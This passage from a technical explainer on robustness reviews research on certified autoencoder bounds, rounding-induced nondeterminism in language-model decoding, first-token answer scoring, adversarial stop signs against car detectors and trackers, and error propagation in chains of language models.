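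Two decoders with the same encoder can therefore have different limits. Suppose $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $\|J\|$ is 0.5. If the first decoder stays within *r* in 97.7% of undisturbed runs, the guaranteed *R* is 0.4. If a more sensitive decoder stays within *r* in only 84% of runs, the guaranteed *R* falls to 0.2, and at 50% there is no guarantee.

More noise raises $\sigma_{\min}$ but eventually lowers *p*. Camuto and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and found that those trained with more encoder noise tolerated larger disturbances. But adding noise to a finished system may not help. Suppose the representation is a single number, the decoder outputs that number unchanged, and both *r* and $\|J\|$ are 1. The guaranteed *R* is 0.96 with noise of 0.25, 0.85 with noise of 0.5 and 0.48 with noise of 1, and there is no guarantee with noise of 1.5. In the experiment, the decoder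 also adapted to the noise during training, which may explain much of the benefit. Noise can help a fixed decoder if bad reconstructions come only from a thin slice of representations, because most random draws miss it.

### Guarantees set before training

The theorem applies to a finished autoencoder, whose *p* and $\|J\|$ someone has to measure. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, instead fix the gains in advance by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. Let *a* be the largest gain allowed for the decoder, *b* the largest allowed for the encoder's average representation, and $\|\sigma\|$ the length of the vector of standard deviations, which they also fix. They then require the output to stay within *r* with a probability above *ε*. For every image, the tolerated disturbance is at least

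$$R\ \ge\ \frac1b\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac ra\right)^2-4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

as long as the expression under the root is positive. In a system without noise, the multiplied gains would give a limit of *r*/(*ab*), so this is the earlier bound with an allowance for randomness.

Suppose *r* is 8, *ε* is 0.5, $\|\sigma\|$ is 0.1 and the encoder's gain is 5. Lowering the decoder's gain from 10 to 5 then raises the guaranteed *R* from about 0.11 to about 0.22. Barrett and colleagues used these values of *r* and *ε* in their experiments on handwritten digits. An *r* of 8 is a generous tolerance, because if each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, a distance of 8 is enough to switch 64 of an image's 784 pixels between black and white.

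In the experiments, the measured margins always exceeded the guaranteed ones, often by a lot. Lower gains made the autoencoders more robust but their reconstructions worse. Barrett and colleagues found useful gains only between about 5 and 10. Below that range the reconstructions were too poor, and above it the autoencoders were about as robust as ordinary ones.

The gain limit helps explain why the representations in these autoencoders spread out much more widely than in an ordinary one. A decoder with a gain of 5 can produce two images that are 10 apart only if their representations are at least 2 apart. The wider spread makes it harder to generate new images by drawing representations from the standard bell curve, because few of the representations from training lie there. Barrett and colleagues could reduce the spread by giving more weight to the training penalty that keeps representations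 close to that curve.

### Does only the overall function matter?

In a single finished system without internal noise, the division into encoder and decoder is irrelevant, because only the overall function from input to output determines how the output responds to a changed input. An engineer can enlarge every shift in the representation and shrink the decoder's gain to match without changing any output, as with the rescaled networks of Stock and colleagues. Whether a shift of 0.1 in the representation is large or small therefore depends on the decoder.

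But replacing the decoder usually changes the overall function. The two decoders in the stop-sign example share an encoder but compute different functions, which is why only one label flips. The bounds of Nern and colleagues are consistent with the objection in this respect, since they depend only on the finished encoder and linear layer, not on how they were trained.

The division helps an engineer see what changing one part can achieve. In the image experiment with noise of 0.1, further training of the decoder alone cut the squared error to about a quarter of its previous value. But the benefit of a new decoder also depends on the encoder. A decoder that ignores one number in the representation is more robust only if the disturbance reaches that number, and the encoder determines whether it does. A decoder that does better than another with one encoder may do worse with a different encoder,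 so experimenters have to try several combinations.

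## How does the choice of words make a language model's output stable or unstable?

A language model's decoder runs once for every token it writes, whereas an image classifier's runs once per image. A 250-token reply therefore takes 250 choices. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for later ones, so a disturbance as small as a rounding error can change the rest of the text.

### One token at a time

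*LLM-42* (2026) describes two phases of text generation. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and caches intermediate results for each token. In the second, decode, the model processes the newest token at each step, adds its results to the cache and produces the next token. At each decode step, the final layer of TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters, computes 32,000 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. Each score is a sum of 2,048 products.

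Sometimes the two best tokens have almost the same score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", which could continue with "eggs" or "butter". If a rounding error puts "butter" ahead, greedy decoding picks it, and the model continues a recipe that contains butter.

Even rare changes in token choice can affect many replies. If rounding changed 0.3% of token choices, each independently, about 53% of 250-token replies would contain at least one changed token (1 − 0.997²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53).

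### How computers round the scores

Computers store the numbers inside a language model in formats with limited precision. Three common formats are BF16 and FP16, which use 16 bits per number, and FP32, which uses 32. In each format, one bit holds the sign, some bits set the range of sizes the format can cover, and the rest hold the digits.

| Format | Bits for range | Bits for digits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 8 to 16 |
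|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 |

Suppose the exact scores of two tokens are 12.02 and 12.03. In BF16, both round to 12, and the software breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. In FP16, they round to about 12.023 and 12.031, so the software picks the token with the higher exact score.

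Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

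### Other people's requests as a disturbance

A company that runs a language model usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, which can change the model's replies. In a test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using greedy decoding (temperature 0). The model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

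The 1,000 replies came in 80 versions, but all were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 8 replies can account for at most 8 of the versions, so the 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

The same prompt can produce different outputs because the order in which a graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers changes with the batch size. The software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the chip busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which the user can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that the GPU runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is not the cause, because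 repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

When the company replaced the standard routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, even an improved version of the new routines took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 replies, compared with 26 seconds for the standard ones. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since adopted the new routines, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

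Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured where batching changes a model's top choice of token. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text twice, once alone and once in a batch of 32, and compared its top choices at 32,640 positions. In FP16, 62 choices changed, all at positions where the gap between the top two scores was below 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small. When they compared number formats on one GPU, batching changed 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

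They also found that the effect can disappear by chance at some text lengths. Batch size made no difference for texts of 512 tokens, but for texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at more than half of all positions. A tester who tried only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that batching did not affect the model.

### Hardware, batch size and long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such changes affect benchmark results. They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). All runs used greedy decoding.

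The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.2 percentage points in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME has 30 problems, so 9.2 points is a little under three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem also varied, by an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16.

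On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers in BF16 differed somewhere in their text between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy varied much less than its text, with a standard deviation of about one point in BF16.

In one example, two BF16 runs diverged at a choice between "know" and "have". The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These probabilities correspond to a score gap of about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. A change of 0.125 is a single rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32.

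Rounding errors also affect random sampling, because they change the probabilities the system uses to draw each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore compares token probabilities between runs, which can reveal changes even when the chosen token stays the same.

### Changing only the number format

In these tests, a different batch size or GPU changes the order of many sums at once. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) made a simpler comparison in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, and kept the model, prompt, GPU and greedy decoding rule fixed, processing one prompt at a time. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical text, so any difference between the BF16 and FP16 outputs came from the format.

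Their main model was TinyLlama, with replies of up to 256 tokens. The two formats produced different text for 59% of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On two sets of programming tasks, the replies differed for 64% of problems in HumanEval and 70% in MBPP. Across all the models and tasks they tried, between 49% and 100% of replies differed.

They then compared the 59 diverging prompts with the 41 agreeing ones. For each diverging prompt, they looked at the step where the two runs first chose different tokens, and for each agreeing prompt, at a matched random step. The table shows each group's averages. The first row is the distance between the BF16 and FP16 representations after the last of the model's 22 layers, before the final scoring layer.

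| | Diverging prompts | Agreeing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two representations | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Gap between the top two scores | 0.04 | 5.73 |

The difference in margins is partly built into this comparison, because two runs can only split where the rounding error exceeds the margin. The first row is more informative, because if unusually large errors caused the splits, the representations should differ more in the diverging group. They differed slightly less. The errors in that group did not point more towards the runner-up token either. In a second analysis, the part of the error that affects the gap between the top two tokens averaged 0.025 for diverging prompts and 0.026 for agreeing ones.

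Rounding errors of about the same size occur in every reply, and they change the text when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In 30 of the 59 diverging cases, the two were exactly tied in BF16.

### Grafting one run into another

To find out which part of the model produces the flips, Du and colleagues used 34 prompts for which the flip recurred when they recomputed only that step from scratch. In the BF16 run, they replaced one layer's output with the corresponding output from the FP16 run, ran the rest of the model in BF16, and checked which token scored highest.

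Grafting at one of the first 21 layers switched the choice to the FP16 token in about 36% of cases on average, with no clear trend across layers. Grafting after the last layer switched it in 65% of cases, and grafting after the normalisation step that follows (which rescales the representation) in 71%. An early graft has less effect because the later layers still round in BF16, and their rounding errors can bring back the original choice.

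These results do not fit well with one of Du and colleagues' own estimates, which attributes about 98% of the error in each score to the final scoring layer. That layer still ran in BF16 after the graft at the normalisation step. If its rounding had caused nearly all the flips, the output should have remained the BF16 token, but it did so in only 21% of cases. Errors that arise just before the final layer also seem to matter a good deal.

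The cache also carries errors forward from earlier steps. When Du and colleagues recomputed the diverging step without the stored results, the two formats agreed in 25 of the 59 cases. When they swapped the caches between the two runs, the BF16 model switched to the FP16 token in 47.5% of cases, and the FP16 model switched to the BF16 token in 35.6%.

A further test used the final layer to read off the model's leading token at earlier layers. At the next-to-last layer, the leading token was already the eventual output for 90% of the prompts on which the two formats agreed, but for only 39% of those on which they diverged. Even for the diverging prompts, the two formats had the same leading token 97% of the time at that layer, so the disagreement nearly always arose when the final layer ranked the tokens.

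### Repairing the near-ties

If flips happen at near-ties, a system could do extra computation at only those steps. Du and colleagues recomputed the final layer in FP32 whenever the gap between the top two scores was below 0.001. They did this at no more than about 1.4% of steps, and it slowed generation by less than 4%. Exact agreement between the BF16 and FP16 runs rose from 41% to 63% on GSM8K, from 36% to 61% on HumanEval, and from 30% to 55% on MBPP.

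Recomputing only the top two scores worked just as well, so the error had almost never moved a third token into first place. Rounding the scores into coarser bins had no effect because the two formats had computed different scores, and the rounding mostly preserved the difference.

BF16 scores between 8 and 16 are either equal or at least 0.0625 apart, so in that range a threshold of 0.001 picks out exact ties, even though it is well below the average score error of about 0.026. The repair ran on 30 of the 59 diverging prompts and fixed 22. In the other 29, the gap at the first split was above the threshold.

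Using FP32 for more of the model did not steadily improve agreement on GSM8K:

| What runs in FP32 | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Final layer, at near-ties only | 63% |
| Final layer, at every step | 60% |
| Final layer and the normalisation step before it | 44% |
| All computation, with weights stored in BF16 or FP16 | 88% |
| All computation, with the same FP32 weights | 100% |

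The difference between 63% and 60% is only three prompts and could be chance, but the fall to 44% is less likely to be. Du and colleagues attribute the fall to partial recomputation changing the scores at steps where the two runs already agreed. Suppose rounding puts the same token ahead by 0.03 in both runs. More accurate arithmetic in the last stages might change that lead to 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the other, because the earlier layers still round differently. The runs would then choose different tokens, and all later text could change.

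Full FP32 computation avoids this because it also removes the rounding differences in the earlier layers. The two runs then differ only in their stored weights, which are rounded to BF16 in one run and FP16 in the other. With this difference, 12% of replies still differ, and using the same weights in both runs makes them match. The explanation fits all six rows, though Du and colleagues did not trace the new splits one by one.

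The repair's benefit varied widely between models and chips. All rows below are for GSM8K. The first four use A10G GPUs, and the last two compare BF16 with FP8, an 8-bit format that keeps only three bits for the digits.

| Setting | Agreement before repair | Agreement after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |
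| Qwen2.5-3B on an L4 GPU | 30% | 50% |
| TinyLlama, FP8 in the final layer only | 30% | 100% |
| TinyLlama, FP8 in every linear layer | 10% | 11% |

In the two FP8 rows, repairing the final layer is enough when only that layer uses FP8. The layer then receives identical representations in both runs, so recomputing it in FP32 gives identical scores. (The threshold had to rise to 0.25 because FP8 makes larger errors.) When every linear layer uses FP8, the representations reaching the final layer already differ too much for this repair to work. The DeepSeek model has a similar problem, since its internal values become unstable in FP16 and sometimes stop being valid numbers.

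The repair also helped less with larger batches, raising agreement by 17 points for single prompts, by 7 points for batches of 2 and 4, and not at all for batches of 8. Changing the batch size from 1 to 8 shifted the representation by about as much as changing the format did, so the size of the error does not explain the decline. Du and colleagues suggest that the new order of addition creates another version of the text, so that recomputing the final layer adds new splits instead of removing old ones.

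When the leading tokens are nearly tied, *MarginGate* (2026) recomputes the step in a way that does not depend on the batch. If the token changes, it also corrects the newest entry in the cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, it checked 18.56% of steps, far more than Du and colleagues' repair did, but it made the text identical across batch sizes.

Another approach is to train the model to have fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty for small gaps between the top two tokens. The share of GSM8K replies that changed with the batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The penalty applies whether or not the top token is correct. An earlier version, meant to widen the gap between the correct token and its best rival, backfired. When the correct token started in third or seventh place, training moved it closer to the top token and created new near-ties.

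### When different text gives the same result

A user who wants a working program may not care whether the text is identical. Du and colleagues therefore compared the BF16 and FP16 runs in several ways:

| Model and task | Identical text | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, GSM8K | 41% | 58% (same final number) |
| TinyLlama, HumanEval | 32% | 100% (both programs pass or both fail) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 26.2% | 97.6% (both programs pass or both fail) |
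| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 18–25%, depending on the prompt format | 81% (both answers right or both wrong) |

The second row is weak evidence because TinyLlama solved fewer than 1% of the programming tasks in either format, and two failing programs count as the same result. The third row is much better evidence because Qwen2.5-3B solved about half of the tasks, so unrelated programs would have had the same result only about half the time. Changing the format changed 4 of the 164 results.

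The same model was much less stable on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but 19 of the 100 problems changed between right and wrong. Nine problems, a third of those it solved in BF16, came out wrong in FP16, and ten were right only in FP16. If the two runs' results had been unrelated, about 40 problems would have changed at the same accuracies.

One likely reason for the contrast is that many different programs can do the same thing, while a changed digit in a calculation usually carries through to the answer. Digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as among all tokens. The model's skill may matter too. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the GSM8K problems in its usual chat format, had answers that switched between right and wrong on only 2%.

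*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) deliberately made much larger changes to the text by forcing models to begin their replies with each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn. The chat version of Gemma4-31B, a newer open model, normally gives its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, but it was right almost as often when it had to start with one of the others. These accuracy figures are averages, so some individual answers may still have changed.

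### First-token scores and written answers

Evaluators can avoid the cascade on multiple-choice questions by comparing the scores a model gives to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply. Two studies from 2024 tested whether these scores match the answers models write.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues compared the option a chat model chooses in its written reply with the option that has the highest first-token score. They tested six models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families on 414 survey questions about public issues and on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and trained a classifier to find the chosen option in the written reply. On the survey questions, the two choices differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama-2 model. On MMLU, the disagreement ranged from 9% for Mixtral to 51% for the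 same Llama-2 model, whose accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first-token scores.

Refusals caused much of the disagreement between first-token scores and written answers on the survey questions, and imitation of the prompt caused some of it. When the prompt contained a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama-2 model's first-token scores favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

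*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared how the two methods respond to typos, swapped letters, swapped words and reordered options in MMLU questions. The researchers tested four models and measured how much each model's answers to the same question varied, using entropy, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 2 if the answers are split evenly among four options.

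| Model | Disagreement between the two methods | Entropy with reordered options, first token | Entropy with reordered options, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were steadier than answers taken from first-token scores for the three models in which the two often disagreed. For Mistral, which usually began its reply with the option letter, written answers were no steadier, and with typos they were slightly less consistent (0.34 against 0.32).

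Repeated refusals could also lower the entropy, and the smallest Llama-2 model refused up to half of the questions in the survey test. But on MMLU, the written answers were also more accurate for the three models with high disagreement, so refusals probably don't explain most of the difference there.

The models in both studies are now old, but later work has helped explain the disagreement. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* distinguishes misleading openings, such as "A possible answer could be C", from replies whose first word is not an option. It proposes writing the start of the reply for the model, so that the next token has to be the answer.

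Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show how badly scoring can fail without this step. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with five numbers as the permitted answers. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example, the model assigned a probability of almost 1 to the letter A and about five in a trillion to the five numbers combined. The scoring program still compared the probabilities of the five numbers and returned a forecast.

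Those forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right, averaging 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62. They recommend checking the permitted answers' total probability before trusting a comparison between them.

First-token scores can also work well. When the Qwen3 models only had to answer a question with one of four letters, the highest-scoring letter matched the written answer whenever the reply contained a recognisable answer.

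## How do trackers, memory and planners change the robustness of the final action?

A car's detector fails if it misses a stop sign in an image, and the whole system fails if the car passes the stop line. Either failure can happen without the other, so a car can stop correctly even when its detector makes mistakes.

Unlike a stage without memory, a tracker also uses earlier images, so it can fill in a missing detection or prolong a wrong one.

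### Two thresholds in a tracker

Trackers commonly filter out brief errors with two thresholds. They start following an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive images, and drop it only after several consecutive misses. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined a recommended setting for a camera that takes 30 images a second, in which the tracker starts after 6 detections and drops an object after 60 misses. The detector would therefore have to miss a stop sign for two seconds without interruption before the tracker dropped it.

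Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in more than 98% of images to affect the tracker, which no published attack had done at the time. The figure comes from 59/60, because the tracker keeps an object that is detected even once in 60 images. Even a 98% miss rate does not guarantee that the tracker loses the object. If the detector missed the object in each image independently with probability 59/60, it would miss it in all of the next 60 images only 36% of the time. At a 90% miss rate, the chance is about 0.2%.

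The 98% figure depends on the threshold, which is the number of consecutive misses after which the tracker drops an object. Real systems often use lower thresholds, so Jia and colleagues also tested a tracker with a threshold of five. At a miss rate of 90%, the detector misses five images in a row 59% of the time.

The tracker's memory can also make a brief error last longer. When a disturbance changed where an object seemed to be, the tracker computed a false velocity and followed it away from the real object. With the recommended setting, the false track could last two seconds, and the tracker needed another 6 detections to pick up the real object again. In tests on 20 video clips, disturbing the object's apparent position in three consecutive images nearly always caused the tracker to lose the object, while suppressing the detections caused this in at most 25% of cases. These tests used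 recorded video, so they do not show how a car would have reacted.

### Missed detections far from the stop sign

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested whether missed detections make a car run a stop sign. The researchers filmed five combinations of an altered stop sign and a detector from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often the detector found the sign at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then removed detections at random to match the measured miss rates. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a lane-following planner from Baidu's driving software, and standard controllers for speed and steering. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40, 48 and 56 kilometres per hour), with ten runs per condition from different starting positions.

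Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed between 5.2% and 71.2% of the altered signs, but the car never ran the stop sign. In every run, the tracker was already following the sign when the car reached its braking point. At 30 miles per hour, the car had to brake about 15 metres before the line. One of the altered signs was still detected 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker did not lose it.

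The 71.2% figure overstates the harm the disturbance did. The detector, YOLO v2, could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time when averaged over the same distances as the 71.2% figure. Between 5 and 20 metres, the range that mattered for stopping, it missed the altered sign 33.1% of the time and the unaltered one 32.5%, so the tracker had almost no additional errors to correct.

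The results for a newer detector, YOLO v5, are more informative, because the alteration had a clear effect at some distances:

| Distance to the sign | Detection rate, unaltered sign | Detection rate, altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% |

At 35 miles per hour, the car had to start braking about 20 metres before the line. The alteration hid the sign when the car was far away, but by 20 metres the detector found it almost every time. The car stopped mainly because the detector found the sign early enough, and the tracker only had to fill short gaps between detections.

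Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence for any single condition, since the true violation rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). All 150 runs together suggest that the average rate across conditions was at most about 2%.

The result also depended on how hard the car could brake. Stopping from 35 miles per hour within 20 metres takes a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared. The researchers repeated the YOLO v5 test at that speed with a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared. The car ran the sign in 20% of trials with a tracker that dropped objects after six misses, and in 50% with one that dropped them after five. With the harder braking, neither tracker led to a violation. This is probably because gentle braking has to begin about 36 metres before the line, where the detector hardly ever found the altered sign. Whether the same detector errors cause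 a violation can therefore depend on the planner.

Missed pedestrians were far more dangerous than missed stop signs. Under a disturbance that hides pedestrians, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of 90 runs. The detectors often missed pedestrians at much shorter distances than they missed stop signs. YOLO v2 missed 86% of pedestrians between 15 and 20 metres away, so it did not recover before the car had to brake.

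Disturbances designed with the whole system in view raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points.

### Four commercial cars

Published attacks also had little effect on most of the commercial cars tested in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They tested each pair with six altered signs, three times each, driving at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

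In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the altered sign in all three runs. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it missed the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported on detectors the attacks weren't designed against. With only three runs per combination, however, an attack that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to 63%.

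This study tested driver assistance rather than automatic braking, so a car passed if its display showed the sign when the driver needed it. The car could pass even if its detector had missed the sign in many images.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the low success rate. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an unseen object within three seconds.

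With this kind of memory, a single early detection can be enough, but memory does not explain all the results. The altered signs fooled only one car, which had the memory, and never fooled the one car without it. The researchers designed the signs using publicly available detectors, so the cars' own detectors may have recognised most of them.

### Ten chances to detect a sign

Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to make a false one appear. Suppose a car has *m* independent chances to detect a sign and stores it after one detection. To hide a real sign, a disturbance has to succeed every time. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If *p* is its chance of success at each moment, the overall chances are

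$$\text{hiding}=p^m\qquad\qquad\text{appearing}=1-(1-p)^m$$

A disturbance that hides a sign 90% of the time at each of ten moments hides it for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A disturbance that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time at each moment makes it appear at least once in 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

A disturbance's average success rate over all images can be very misleading when the car remembers the signs it detects. If a disturbance always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second half, its average success rate is 50%. But with this pattern, an attempt to hide a real sign always fails because the car stored the sign during the first half, while an attempt to make a false sign appear always succeeds.

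Wang and colleagues used a version of the hiding formula to recalculate the success of published disturbances. One disturbance hid a stop sign in 56.8% of images but had a calculated 6.6% chance of hiding it throughout a vehicle's approach. Another hid the sign in 87.1% of images and had a calculated 45.1% chance of hiding it throughout. These calculations assume that the chance of hiding the sign on one stretch of road is independent of what happens on the others.

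A designer can reduce false signs by requiring more than one detection, as the tracker does when it waits for several before following an object. The table shows the results for the ten-moment example when the detections do not have to be consecutive.

| Detections required | A real sign stays hidden | A false sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

Each row adds up to 100% because the detector fires 10% of the time both for a real sign that is hard to see and for a false one. The tracker receives the same pattern of detections in both cases, so no rule that only counts detections can tell them apart. The designer has to decide which error is worse or give the system more information, such as a map of known signs.

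The results also change if the moments are correlated. In the extreme case, the disturbance works either at all ten moments or at none. The overall chance is then the same as the chance at a single moment, 90% for hiding and 10% for appearing, so the memory makes no difference.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a disturbance hides a sign at every moment on the half of drives with low sun, and with 80% probability at each moment on the other half. The average is still 90%, but the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach rises from 35% to 55%. If a false sign never appears on half of drives and appears with 20% probability at each moment on the other half, the chance that it appears at least once falls from 65% to 45%.

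Missed detections are likely to be correlated when the car moves only about half a metre between images, as in the earlier example, because the sign looks almost the same in consecutive images. Ten such images offer far fewer than ten independent chances to detect the sign, so a tester who assumed independence would overestimate how well the memory protects against missed signs.

### Errors that reach the planner

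A planner can sometimes compensate for errors that get past the tracker, because it makes a new plan many times a second. If the car briefly loses sight of a vehicle ahead and starts to speed up, it can still brake when the vehicle reappears. Tests on recorded drives miss this effect because no planner reacts to the detector's output. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that standard scores for detectors and trackers count all errors equally, although some require a much stronger reaction from the planner than others.

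In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) tested which errors matter by changing the information a simulated car's perception system sends to its controls. They ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 with errors, in which cars crossed an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path.

Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, delayed information and errors in direction all made collisions significantly more likely. A gradual shift in the vehicles' positions did not, but it did reduce the smallest distance between the car and the nearest vehicle, so counting only collisions would overstate the car's robustness to the shift. The smaller margin could matter at a busier intersection or at a higher speed.

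### Errors in language-model pipelines

Developers also chain language models, so that one works on text another has written. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the reliability of such a chain. If each of *t* steps is right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and no later step can repair an error, the chain is right with probability $p^t$. A chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable therefore succeeds about 37% of the time.

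The formula for hiding a sign has the same form as the one for a chain without repair, but it gives the chance that the system fails, not the chance that it succeeds. A car with memory needs only one correct detection out of many, whereas a chain without repair fails if any step is wrong.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how errors pass through a chain of four language models that writes financial reports. The first model extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the report, and the fourth reviews it. Each model sees only the text from the previous one. Singh and Pawar put 346 wrong numbers into the extracted figures and checked how many remained in the final report.

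Without any checks, 60.7% of the wrong numbers survived. When a program compared the figures with reference data at every handoff and passed corrections on to the next model, only 16.2% survived. However, in about a third of the cases that the program caught, the next model dropped the wrong number without using the right one, which left gaps in the report.

Singh and Pawar also tried a single check at the end, after which 58.4% of the errors survived. This check could only flag errors, not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived. The result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than having one. In a separate test, a number-matching program with reference data found 91.9% of the errors right after they entered the chain and 67.1% in the final text. A late check that could correct errors would probably have helped,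 though less than an early one.

The chain did not amplify the errors in the strict sense, because nearly 40% of the wrong numbers disappeared without any check. But a wrong number that remains can cause further errors. Singh and Pawar give the example of a company whose costs are recorded as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next model calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the writing model attributes the rise to supply problems. The reviewing model does not flag an error because the statements are consistent with one another.

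A tracker can recover from missed detections because each new camera image provides fresh evidence about the same sign. The later models in the financial chain receive no new evidence about the company's costs, so they can detect an implausible figure but cannot check it against the filing.

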